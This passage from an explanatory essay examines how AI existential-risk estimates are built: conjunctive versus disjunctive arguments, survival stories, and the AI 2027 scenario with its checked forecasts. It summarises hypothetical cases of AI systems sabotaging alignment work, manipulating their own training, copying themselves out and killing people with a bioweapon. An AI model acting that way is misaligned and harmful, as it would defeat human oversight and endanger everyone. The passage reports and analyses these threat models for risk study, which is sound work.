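This is a good defence of multiplying, but businesses can measure what share of people complete each step, and nobody has comparable data on how often civilizations that build APS systems meet each condition. For AI risk, splitting the estimate mainly helps by making the reasoning easier to examine. There is much less reason to expect it to make the total accurate.

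### Whether Carlsmith's estimate commits the fallacy

Carlsmith knew about the fallacy, so he made each probability conditional on the earlier conditions and said that the product was a lower bound. He also wrote a version with only three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is about 4.6%, close to the original 5.1%. This match is only weak evidence that he wasn't biased towards 50% at each step. Such a bias should have made the shorter version's product much higher, but he wrote that version after settling on the long one and tried to keep the two consistent.

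Soares's estimates provide a better check. He gives the three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His quick guesses for the six-condition version gave 69%. Doubling the number of steps lowered his answer by only eight percentage points and left it far above Carlsmith's 5%, so most of the gap between them must come from what they believe about AI.

One such disagreement, between Soares and Carlsmith, is about disempowerment. Soares thinks few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so he doubts there would be many warnings before the final disaster. He also expects people to waste any warning they get. His example is COVID-19, which he thinks will not lead the world to ban risky experiments on viruses. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but pointed out that much smaller disasters, such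 as Chernobyl, had changed how people treated nuclear power. If a rogue AI system killed 50 million people and everybody knew it, he would expect a worldwide backlash.

Carlsmith was sympathetic to the idea that few systems would do great damage without going on to disempower humanity. He replied that he had been thinking about revising his figure for disempowerment to connect it more closely with damage. This suggests that he had not fully taken the earlier conditions into account. Raising the figure from 40% to 60%, for example, would raise the overall probability of disaster from 5.1% to 7.7%.

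He doesn't think he missed many routes, since almost any story in which AI takes over involves strong incentives and hard alignment problems. He thinks cases outside the six conditions make up well under half of the risk from power-seeking AI. If so, the total risk is less than twice the product of the six conditions' probabilities.

Excessive caution about each figure is harder to rule out. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of every condition except catastrophe raises the product to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8%. Nobody can judge these probabilities to within ten points, so the error Soares suspects could go undetected.

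The 5% was probably somewhat too low given Carlsmith's own beliefs, but not because he misused the multiplication rule. Critics who think it was far too low need to say which conditions he misjudged, as Soares does. Shortening the chain would not help them because, as Carlsmith notes, a short argument can hide how many things have to be true, and some predictions do depend on many conditions. His example is the prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them.

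### When the probabilities are themselves uncertain

For his 2022 essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates asked 42 people, 14 of whom considered themselves experts, to estimate conditions like Carlsmith's for a catastrophe caused by AI that nobody controls. Their estimates of the overall risk were roughly between 10% and 50%. To account for people's uncertainty about each condition, he modelled the whole spread of possible answers rather than relying on averages, using a method developed by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord. His best estimate was 1.6%, and he concluded that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

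A small example shows how average estimates can be reasonable even when the risk is probably low. Suppose a disaster requires two links, each with a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9. The two values are equally likely and the links' values are independent, so there are four equally likely cases. The last column shows what happens if both links are instead required for humanity to survive.

| First link | Second link | Risk if disaster needs both links | Risk if survival needs both links |
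|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Mean | | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Median | | 0.09 | 0.91 |

When disaster requires both links, the risk is below 0.1 in three of the four cases, because one link with a low probability is enough to make the product small. Longer chains make this effect stronger. This supports Bates's claim that most of the possible worlds consistent with a moderate average risk may be fairly safe.

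This does not mean that the moderate average is too high. If 400 civilizations were spread evenly over the four cases, about 1, 9, 9 and 81 of them would meet disaster, or 100 in total. Someone who does not know which case is real should therefore put the probability of disaster at 0.25. The median is lower because most of this risk comes from one bad case. Forecasters also use the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 0.13. It can be a good way to combine several people's opinions, but here it predicts only half of the disasters.

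The result also depends on whether the links vary independently. If the two links always had the same value, the risk would be either 0.01 or 0.81, and the mean would rise from 0.25 to 0.41. Estimates of AI risk may well be correlated in this way. Among the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, Daniel Kokotajlo gave at least 75% to every condition, while Ben Garfinkel gave 30% or less to three of them. Combining one reviewer's figure for difficulty with another's for disempowerment produces many middling risk estimates that neither reviewer believes.

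The spread of possible risks is most useful for deciding what to find out. In the example, learning that the first link has a probability of 0.1 would lower the mean risk from 0.25 to 0.05, and learning that it is 0.9 would raise it to 0.45. Bates therefore recommends spending much more on research into whether we live in a high-risk or low-risk world. He does not treat his low estimate as a reason to stop taking precautions, and he expects most measures that were worthwhile before to remain so.

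Soares thinks Carlsmith's low figure comes partly from making disaster, not survival, depend on a chain of conditions. If survival requires several conditions to hold, the same uncertainty makes most possible worlds very dangerous. In his example, humanity is alive in 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and deal with it competently. He assigns these conditions illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which give a 22.5% chance of survival and a 77.5% chance of disaster.

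Carlsmith answers that people might survive without meeting all three of Soares's conditions. For instance, they might succeed in less than 20 years. This objection weakens Soares's calculation more than the existence of other routes to disaster weakens Carlsmith's. Carlsmith's conditions are together sufficient for catastrophe, so if his figures are right, another route can only raise the risk above 5.1%. Soares needs each of his conditions to be necessary for survival. If any of them is not, the chance of survival can be higher than 22.5%, and his calculation no longer shows that the risk is at least 77.5%.

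## Arguments that offer many routes to disaster

In Carlsmith's argument, disaster requires all six conditions, so a critic has to defeat only one of them. The researcher Kaj Sotala tried to avoid this weakness by describing many ways AI could cause a catastrophe, any one of which would be enough. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), a summary of his book chapter, he observes that most discussion had assumed a single story. In that story, a research group builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general abilities like a person's, and the AGI becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Critics can fairly complain that a story this specific has many details that could be wrong, and people who concentrate on it may overlook other dangers.

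Sotala builds his scenarios by varying the answers to five questions: how large an advantage AI gains over humanity, how capable it is when it turns against people, where its capabilities come from, how it becomes free to act, and how many such systems there are. One combination of answers gives the classic takeover. Another gives a gradual takeover, in which companies and governments hand decisions to many AI systems because it is profitable, until they can't do without them. In a third scenario, many weak and misaligned systems attack even though they expect to fail, because each thinks a stronger rival would otherwise act first. In a fourth, a company never releases its AI adviser but follows all its advice, and becomes the world's dominant power.

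This scheme greatly weakens two strong premises of the classic story. The AI need not be superintelligent, since great skill at cyberwarfare, biological warfare or manipulating people might be enough. It need not escape either, because its owners might release it for profit, for ideological or criminal reasons, out of desperation, or because they trust it.

The scenarios do not all end equally badly. Sotala counts an event as catastrophic if it causes serious global harm and at least ten million deaths. In the scenario with many weak systems, people eventually contain them, though he suggests that such a disaster could still contribute to an existential one by weakening institutions. Anyone estimating existential risk therefore can't count every scenario on his list as an existential catastrophe.

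A catastrophe still requires an AI system to have both dangerous capabilities and the freedom to use them. Suppose there are three possible sources of such capabilities, each with a 20% chance, and three ways for the system to become free, each with a 30% chance, all independent. Any particular pairing then has a 6% chance. The chance of at least one source is 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%, and the chance of at least one way of becoming free is 1 − 0.7³, or 65.7%. The chance of both is about 32%, which is more than five times the chance of any one pairing but well below the 54% from adding up all nine.

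### How the total depends on overlap

Adding goes wrong here because several pairings can occur together. For two routes A and B,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B),

and the last term removes the cases that the sum counts twice. With five routes that have a 5% chance each, the total could be any of the following.

| Relation between the five routes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| No two can happen together | 25% |
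| All are independent | 22.6% |
| All happen together or not at all | 5% |

The middle figure is 1 − 0.95⁵. However the routes are related, the total risk lies between the largest of their probabilities and the sum of them. Someone who knows only the five separate figures therefore can't tell whether the total is 5%, 25% or something in between.

The routes to disaster are likely to overlap somewhat. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala (2016) describes four ways AI could gain a decisive advantage over people and points out that they can occur together. For example, an AI system that had gradually acquired a great deal of power might later find a way to make itself far more powerful.

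Extinction seems different because it can happen only once. If each of the five routes has a 5% chance of being the one that actually ends humanity, these outcomes exclude each other and the chances add up to 25%. But people often estimate the chance that a route would end humanity if no other disaster came first. These estimates do not simply add up, because in some futures where one route would have ended humanity, another has already done so.

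Routes can also share a requirement. Suppose all five routes require somebody to build very powerful AI, which has a 25% chance of happening. If it happens, each route has an independent 20% chance of leading to disaster. Each route still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of disaster by at least one route is 0.25 × (1 − 0.8⁵), or 16.8%. Adding more routes of the same kind could never raise it above 25%.

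The forum post *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* raises this objection against people who say that many separate lines of reasoning support AI risk. In its example, Mary will buy something at the supermarket if she is hungry, thirsty or in need of a coffee machine. But she also needs money and an open shop, so a purchase is less likely than her many possible reasons suggest. The post treats explosive self-improvement by AI as a hidden requirement of the same kind. This is too strong as an objection to Sotala, since his gradual takeover does not need an explosion. But all of his scenarios need AI systems much more capable than those of 2018, so doubts about that requirement count against all of them.

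Considering each route alone can also make the total too low. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts decisive catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover, with accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms such as misinformation, cyberattacks and the erosion of political institutions gradually weaken society until a modest shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Because none of these harms could destroy humanity alone, someone who assessed each one separately would leave this route out of the total.

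The number of routes to disaster depends on how people categorise the risks. Splitting rogue AI into five types, for example, would make a list longer without making disaster more likely. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reviews published lists and finds their categories "fairly subjective". One list has three types of risk (bad actors, systemic risks and rogue AI), another has four (malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AI), and others have only two.

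A list of routes is more useful for choosing safeguards. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates misaligned AI, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment because they may have different causes and require different safeguards. It adds that these routes can interact, but that this does not justify merging them into one universal equation for risk.

### Several arguments for one conclusion

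An argument for AI risk does not always describe a separate route to disaster. The research group AI Impacts has collected ten arguments that AI poses an existential risk. Four are about people losing control to competent systems with goals of their own, to what is in effect a second species with superior abilities, to systems that make better decisions than people do, or to events that move too fast for human choice. Two are about what people might do with AI, either by imposing their values on everyone else or by developing other dangerous technologies sooner. The remaining four appeal to harmful competition, developers' lack of understanding of how their systems work, the size of the changes AI will bring, and the opinions of experts.

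Several of these arguments describe the same event in different terms. A takeover by a "second species" could easily be a takeover by competent systems with goals of their own. The median members of various expert groups often give human extinction or similar disempowerment a probability between 0.4% and 5%, and the argument from expert opinion rests on these estimates without describing a route to disaster. AI Impacts warns in a footnote that the ten arguments often do not point to independent scenarios or use independent evidence.

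The probabilities of different routes to disaster combine by the rule for "or", whereas an argument is a reason to raise or lower one's credence in a conclusion. How much a further argument should change that credence depends on what it adds to the earlier ones. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% credence in catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 9, and hears an argument that doubles the odds. The credence rises to 18%. A second argument that doubles the odds on separate grounds raises it to 31%, but one that only restates the first should leave it at 18%. If the reader let each of the ten arguments double the odds as though all were separate, the odds would reach 1,024 to 9, a credence of more than 99%. In the discussion below the list, one participant advises against asking how much each argument multiplies the odds, because those effects are not independent.

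An additional argument helps more when it rests on separate evidence. Bales (2025) notes that he and Kasirzadeh discuss related threats using different framings and evidence, which strengthens the case for taking the whole family of threats seriously. By contrast, the experts in the tenth argument have presumably heard many of the other nine, so a reader who has already weighed those should not give the experts' opinion full weight.

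Refuting an argument is also different from preventing the disaster it describes. One objection to the second-species argument is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but do not dominate them. If the objection succeeds, the analogy with other species is a poor reason to expect an AI takeover, but AI systems are no less able to carry one out. Making AI systems easier to shut down, however, could reduce the danger even if every argument on the list were sound.

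### Soares's list of things that must go right

Soares also calls the danger disjunctive, but he lists requirements for survival. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, posted as So8res (2022), he replied to people who thought he was predicting a narrow and improbable outcome. He believes disaster happens in most possible futures and survival is the narrow outcome.

Soares's requirements fall into three groups. The state of the world must allow somebody to use AGI to prevent disaster, and a leading organisation must know how to do this and have enough time. Researchers must solve alignment, which includes noticing every lethal problem early enough to fix it and doing much of the work before there is an AGI to study. The organisation must also be able to tell real solutions from false ones under great pressure, and must keep the technology from leaking. Soares puts the chance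 of ruin from misalignment within present lifetimes above 90%, not counting misuse.

If survival requires A, B and C, then failure at any one of them leads to disaster. If three groups of requirements each have a 50% chance of being met, given that the earlier groups were met, the chance of survival is 12.5% and the chance of ruin is 87.5%. Soares does not calculate his figure this way. He acknowledges that the requirements are correlated and that multiplying separate estimates would repeat the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. If humanity could solve one of these problems, it would probably be good at solving the others, so survival is more likely than the product of separate estimates suggests.

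He concludes that lengthening the list can't push his estimated chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. Strictly, this holds only if a competent humanity would meet every requirement. He thinks he is unlikely to be wrong, and cites the United States government's response to COVID-19, which included banning private tests. His confidence therefore comes mostly from a low opinion of human institutions, and the number of requirements adds less than it seems to. He also concedes that some requirements can replace others. For example, a good enough technical solution might prevent ruin without worldwide coordination.

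A commenter called titotal objects that Soares relies on an unstated premise, that an early misaligned AI would defeat humanity. Titotal thinks this is quite unlikely, and adds that an AI could do things people don't want without causing extinction. The objection applies to every failure on the list, because each leads to ruin only if the AI wins. Suppose there is a 92% chance that humanity fails to meet the requirements. The risk of ruin is 92% if a misaligned AI would then certainly win, but 46% if it would win only half the time. Adding more failures to the list would not make up the difference.

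Rob Bensinger, who helped to edit the post, replies that human intelligence is far below what is possible. Evolution did not select people for doing science, and the average person can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head. His strongest example is AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed 2,500 years of human reasoning about the board game Go after playing against itself for about 72 hours. Bensinger calls this a strong hint, though not proof, that AI could outdo people in the physical sciences as easily. The example is a good reason to expect AI systems to far exceed people at many tasks. But Go has fixed rules that a computer can simulate perfectly, and a program can lose practice games without harm. An AI system trying to defeat humanity would have neither advantage, so the premise needs more support than this example provides.

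### The same event in either form

Soares calls the danger disjunctive and Carlsmith presents it as a conjunction, but a debate about which form is correct would be pointless. As a commenter on the post about Mary points out, any such event can be written either as a set of alternatives, each of which may need several conditions, or as a set of conditions, each of which may have several alternatives. For example, Mary buys something if she has money, the shop is open, and she is hungry or thirsty. Equivalently, she buys something if she has money, the shop is open and she is hungry, or if she has money, the shop is open and she is thirsty. The first version has three conditions and the second has two routes, but they describe the same event and so have the same probability.

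*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a formula that mixes the two forms. Let p₁ be the chance of transformative AI, p₂ the chance that it then takes over, p₃ the chance that it is misaligned if it does, and p₄ the chance that an aligned one nevertheless resists correction. Then

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

This is a sum of two routes, each with its own chain of conditions. The routes can't overlap, because the AI is misaligned on one and aligned on the other. With even odds throughout they contribute 12.5% and 6.25%, or 18.75% in total. But the same formula can take the form of a single chain,

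p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × [1 − (1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)],

and it gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, which is again 18.75%.

Describing several routes to an outcome doesn't make it more likely, just as the chance of a coin landing heads doesn't rise because it can do so in rain or in dry weather. The post about Mary quotes a 2011 interview in which Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes the corresponding point about conjunctions. He says that anyone can rephrase a prediction so that it sounds like the product of indefinitely many conditions. Neither a list of routes nor a chain of conditions is evidence about how probable a disaster is, but both can affect how carefully people think. A list can remind them of dangers they would have missed, and a chain can remind them of what would have to happen for each danger to occur.

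### Four survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne list alternative routes to survival instead of disaster, since any one of their four layers of protection is enough for humanity to survive. They describe each layer as a survival story. They consider the next few thousand years, which makes each story harder to sustain than if it only had to hold until 2070.

| Story | Why humanity survives | Main difficulty | Best response |
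|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. | Money and talent are improving AI, and AI may help to improve itself. | Work on lesser harms, such as misinformation. |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful. | Everyone must agree, although each country could gain by continuing. | Use AI accidents to build support for a ban. |
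| Alignment | The goals of extremely powerful systems keep them from destroying humanity. | AI systems and people may compete for resources and for control. | Improve alignment methods and treat AI systems as partners. |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable systems that have the goal of destroying humanity. | Safeguards must work almost perfectly for a very long time. | Build better tools for monitoring and shutdown. |

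The long period matters most for oversight. If safeguards left a risk of only 0.01% a year, independent from one year to the next, the chance of disaster over 5,000 years would be 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%.

Writing T, C, A and O for the stories in the table, from top to bottom, the probability of disaster is

P(doom) = P(not T) × P(not C | not T) × P(not A | not T, not C) × P(not O | not T, not C, not A).

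If each of the four stories has a 50% chance, the risk is 6.25%, while a pessimist who gives each a 10% chance puts the risk at 65.6%. Cappelen and colleagues also describe an "alignment fan", who gives the stories chances of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, in the order of the table, and so puts the risk at 21.6%.

Someone who swapped the alignment fan's figures for alignment and a ban would also arrive at 21.6%, because the order of the factors does not change a product. But the two would have reason to support different policies. The alignment fan might favour research on AI systems' goals and perhaps even rights for AI systems, since the systems may be more willing to live in peace with people who treat them well. The other person might prefer making companies pay for accidents afterwards to licensing systems before release, because licences prevent more accidents and accidents are one of the likelier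 ways for a ban to come about. Cappelen and colleagues don't propose causing accidents, but a safeguard that improves oversight could make a ban less likely. A figure for the total risk can't settle such choices, which also depend on how far each policy would change the chances.

### Who has to prove what

Cappelen and colleagues hope to shift the burden of proof by starting with the question of how humanity will survive. Sceptics often dismiss stories of destruction as speculative, but to answer this question they have to tell a story of their own, which may be just as speculative. Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), describes this as a reversal, because debates about existential risk usually start by assuming that humanity will survive, while this model starts by assuming that powerful AI will destroy it.

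The reversal exposes assumptions that sceptics rarely defend, but its own starting point, that every future outside the four stories is a disaster, also needs a defence. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, concludes that neither side can treat its view as the default, and that each should be confident only once it has given strong arguments. He describes a possible story that the model omits, in which many superhuman AI systems, most or all of them misaligned and beyond human control, prevent one another from taking over. Humanity would survive, although nobody would be overseeing the systems in any normal sense.

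Dung recommends using both methods. Survival stories give an upper bound on the risk, because overlooking one makes the estimate too high, and arguments like Carlsmith's give a lower bound, because they can overlook routes to disaster. Someone who accepted Carlsmith's six figures and gave even odds to each survival story would place the risk between 5.1% and 6.25%, if disaster were defined the same way in both methods. If that person then raised the lower estimate above 10%, as Carlsmith did, the lower bound would exceed the upper one, and at least one set of figures would have to change. This is a useful check, but it doesn't show which figures are wrong.

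Dung also considers replacing several specific arguments with a single general one. It would cover more routes to disaster, so its probability would be closer to the full risk. But if people judge concrete scenarios more easily than general principles, that probability would be harder to estimate. Making a less specific claim therefore has a drawback even for someone who cares only about probability.

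In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept the story about many AI systems as a possible fifth and agree that their method gives an upper bound, but they doubt that the bound is much too high. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter. The friend might stay away for some other reason, but probably won't. This comparison is too favourable to their list, because people have seen many others miss parties, but nobody has seen a civilisation live through the arrival of extremely powerful AI.

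### What even odds assume

Grossi accepts the formula and questions the even odds. His estimate of about 9.4%, which allows for oversight's dependence on aligned AI, comes from splitting that layer in two. He gives oversight in general a 50% chance and divides it equally between methods that need aligned AI and methods that do not. Once alignment has failed, only the second 25% remains, so oversight fails with a probability of 75% and

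P(doom) = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375%.

This is a 50% rise, though Grossi calls it roughly 33%. The additional 3.125 percentage points are half of the old figure and a third of the new one.

The calculation also assumes that methods without AI keep their 25% chance after alignment has failed. They might not, since the misaligned systems could be the hardest to watch. The formula uses the probability that oversight works if the other three stories have already failed, and it doesn't require anyone to start from oversight in general. A person who knew that no aligned AI would be available could still put this conditional probability at 50%. Grossi uses even odds, as do Cappelen and colleagues, but they apply them to different questions.

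Splitting oversight further changes the answer again. Grossi notes that a successful ban on powerful AI is a crude kind of oversight, so oversight can come through aligned AI, through a ban, or through neither. If all three are equally likely, only a third of the 50% remains once alignment and the ban have failed, and the risk rises to about 10.4%.

Adding unknown survival stories lowers the estimated risk of doom. People are bad at foreseeing what a technology will make possible. For example, Bell Laboratories at first saw no use for the laser in telephony. If "something nobody has thought of" becomes a fifth story with even odds, the risk falls to 3.125%. If it instead covers four separate stories, each with even odds, the risk is 0.5⁸, or 0.39%. Grossi concludes that nobody can give a definite probability of doom, only one that depends on what they assume about the unknown stories. Dung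 likewise thinks that adding a story for everything else doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can estimate the probability of a set of futures without some idea of what it contains.

Like Alexander's 50% rule, even odds are an assumption, and the risk they imply depends on how someone divides the possibilities. Three requirements for survival gave a risk of 87.5%, while four ways to survive gave 6.25%, but the gap between these figures is not evidence about AI. Defending either figure requires evidence about the particular steps. For a ban, this could be evidence about how long earlier bans have lasted. Cappelen and colleagues mention several disasters that held back a technology, such as the Hindenburg fire and the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, but they acknowledge that none has shaped technology for anything like a thousand years. That is a reason to give a permanent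 ban less than even odds, however someone divides the other possibilities.

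## Detailed scenarios and why detail can seem to make them likelier

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, follows a single route to disaster almost month by month. Four of the nonprofit's researchers, including former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and forecaster Eli Lifland, wrote the content, and Scott Alexander then rewrote it to make it more engaging.

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that focuses on building AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2026, its AI systems speed up its algorithmic progress by 50%. In 2027, China steals the company's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. That year AI also takes over the research, and each generation of systems builds a better one. Employees notice signs that the systems are sabotaging work on alignment, and a committee of officials and executives votes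 on whether to slow down.

The story has two endings. If the committee votes to keep racing, misaligned systems become superintelligent by the end of 2027, gain control of government and industry, and build a robot economy that does not need people. In 2030 the systems kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. If the committee votes to slow down, the company switches to a safer design and its systems turn out to be aligned. The authors considered the race ending more likely.

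### Why the authors wrote something so specific

Lifland accepts that the details make the story improbable. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), he describes a trade-off: vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific hypotheses are valuable even when each is unlikely. The team tried to choose the most likely course for the most important matters, such as timing, misalignment and the role of government, and then had to fill in the rest. For example, they had to give the AI systems a goal, and chose the pursuit of power and other things useful for almost any goal as ends in themselves. Lifland recalls giving this a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. He also puts the chance that misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50%. If these two details are independent, they alone make the race ending less than a tenth as probable as an AI takeover in general.

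The most probable single sequence of events is calmer than most real futures would be. Lifland imagines an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the likelier option will leave it out every time, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or 52%. Lifland thinks the story should probably have contained more surprises, although each one would have given critics an easy target.

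The authors hoped that a concrete story would reveal questions they had missed, let people check later who had been right, and provoke disagreement. Lunt, in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, quotes Alexander's hope that people would find the story totally wrong and write their own, and then writes an alternative. The project offered $2,500 for a good alternative scenario, but Lifland was disappointed by how few high-quality responses it received.

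Writing out the steps also tested the hope that humanity will slow down if it has to. The team tried to write a happy ending in which solving alignment takes longer than a few months, but could not make the international politics believable. This difficulty is easy to miss when the hope is stated in general terms, because the general statement leaves out who would have to agree and what each would lose by waiting.

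The AI Futures Project trusts the later parts of its story much less than the beginning. Its *About Us* page describes April 2027 as the last period that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction", and the group runs a role-playing exercise that starts in that month. In more than 30 versions of the exercise, some players have ended with AI that follows human intentions, some with misaligned AI, and a few with a world war.

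### Two kinds of criticism

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that people love vivid scenarios but are bad at estimating their probability. He supposes that this scenario depends on eight independent conditions, each with a 5% chance, so the chance of all eight being met is about four in 100 billion. He concludes that the chance of the kind of AI takeover it describes happening within ten years is indistinguishable from zero.

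Marcus's arithmetic is correct, but his result applies only to the whole story coming true on schedule. He points out that if capable research agents arrive late, everything after them moves back. A takeover in 2034 would still be a disaster for humanity, even though it would not match the story. His assumption that the steps are independent is also doubtful, because AI that can do the work of AI researchers would make many of the later steps easier. If each condition had a 50% chance given the earlier ones, the product would be 0.4%, which is 100 million times his figure.

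Some of Marcus's predictions can now be checked. He doubted that reliable agents would truly advance AI research by the end of 2025, and the authors later agreed that they had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research then. He also expected such agents to remain demos in need of debugging for years, but by November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI progress at the company Anthropic was about twice as fast as in the past, mainly because of AI.

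Titotal, the commenter who doubted that an early misaligned AI would defeat humanity, is a computational physicist and made a more technical criticism in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025). The dates had the support of a model that extrapolates METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, in terms of the time a human would need. The authors gave about 40% of their credence to a curve on which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for all the doublings is

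4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months,

so the curve reaches infinity in less than four years, whatever the starting point. One user changed the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model's most likely date for superhuman coding was still in the middle of 2026.

Titotal also drew six curves that arguably fit the same past data but gave dates for superhuman coding ranging from mid-2026 to never. The data available in 2025 were not enough to choose between them. Two of the curves have since proved wrong, because they reached the easier of the two thresholds for superhuman coding in mid-2026 and real systems did not.

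Lifland accepted several of these criticisms and changed the model, but he rejects titotal's view that such forecasts have little value. The criticisms weaken the case for the story's dates more than the case for the rest of it, and Lifland told AXRP that the timelines model mostly explained the authors' reasoning and did not determine the plot. But titotal suspects that the story spread widely because it combined compelling fiction with research that looked rigorous. If so, some readers found the whole story more credible because of a model that gave weak support to the dates alone.

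### How the predictions have fared

Several of the story's predictions for the period up to the end of 2026 are precise enough to check against what had happened by December 2026.

| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading AI company's yearly rate of revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
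| An AI company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading AI company's yearly rate of revenue in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| China starts to merge its AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign of this by August 2026 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, while most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the figure to 70–90%. The largest error was about public attention to AI, which had grown much less than expected.

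Kokotajlo compares actual progress with the story. If events roughly follow it but at 75% of its speed, he expects AI to automate coding in mid-2027. If they move at 60% of its speed, he expects this in early 2028. A general warning that AI may become dangerous can't be used this way because it has no schedule to adjust.

The authors' forecasts have moved both later and earlier. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI, the date by which he thought it as likely as not to have arrived, was 2028 when the story appeared and later moved to 2030. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then reported that coding agents were improving faster than expected, and Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR's estimate was right, AI was already speeding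 up progress as much as the story had projected for five months later. Three months earlier, even the authors' most aggressive forecast had given this much acceleration less than a 4% chance. They now expect AI systems to replace human AI researchers in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down.

Newspapers misreported some of these changes. The authors had chosen 2027 because they thought it was the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, although they thought it would probably arrive later. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, several articles compared that year with a new median, which made the change in the forecast look larger than it was. The title made this mistake easy, since readers will probably take a single year as the forecast.

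The story's record is good for something so detailed, but its authors chose many of the measures and graded their own predictions. The predictions that can be checked so far also come from the easiest part of the story, which mainly extends existing trends. Even when they are correct, as with a revenue forecast, they provide almost no evidence about whether AI systems will hide their goals from their makers, or whether a committee that saw warning signs would vote to keep racing.

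### Slow forecasts were not the accurate ones

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while AI company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts.

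The largest errors were about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Todd had put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at 7%. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had also forecast that AI would score 32% on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people's forecasts. AI reached 94% by September.

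Some forecasts erred in the other direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey whose respondents, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo, expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025. The best actual score was 81%. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth. A single unusually fast period made many forecasts wrong together, so the misses provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

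Todd's results still show that predicting a late date isn't cautious in the sense of claiming little. "AI will not score above 90% on FrontierMath before 2030" rules out every future with faster progress, and events had refuted it by September 2026. A forecaster who wants to claim less has to give a wider range. For three of Todd's formal forecasts, the outcome fell within his range, and the two that missed were much too slow.

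### Comparing two takeover stories

The computer scientist Boaz Barak's July 2026 essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* compares *AI 2027* with the story in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story only as an illustration. In it, an AI called Sable manipulates its own training to strengthen its unintended goals, then smuggles out copies of itself. It releases a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power and laboratories, and eventually makes Earth uninhabitable.

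Barak finds *AI 2027* much more realistic than the other story because it relies less on a sudden jump in ability and more on a series of improving systems inside believable institutions. Since neither story entails the other, the longer one can be more probable if each of its steps is easier to believe. Detail can also show that a story doesn't depend on an implausible event partway through.

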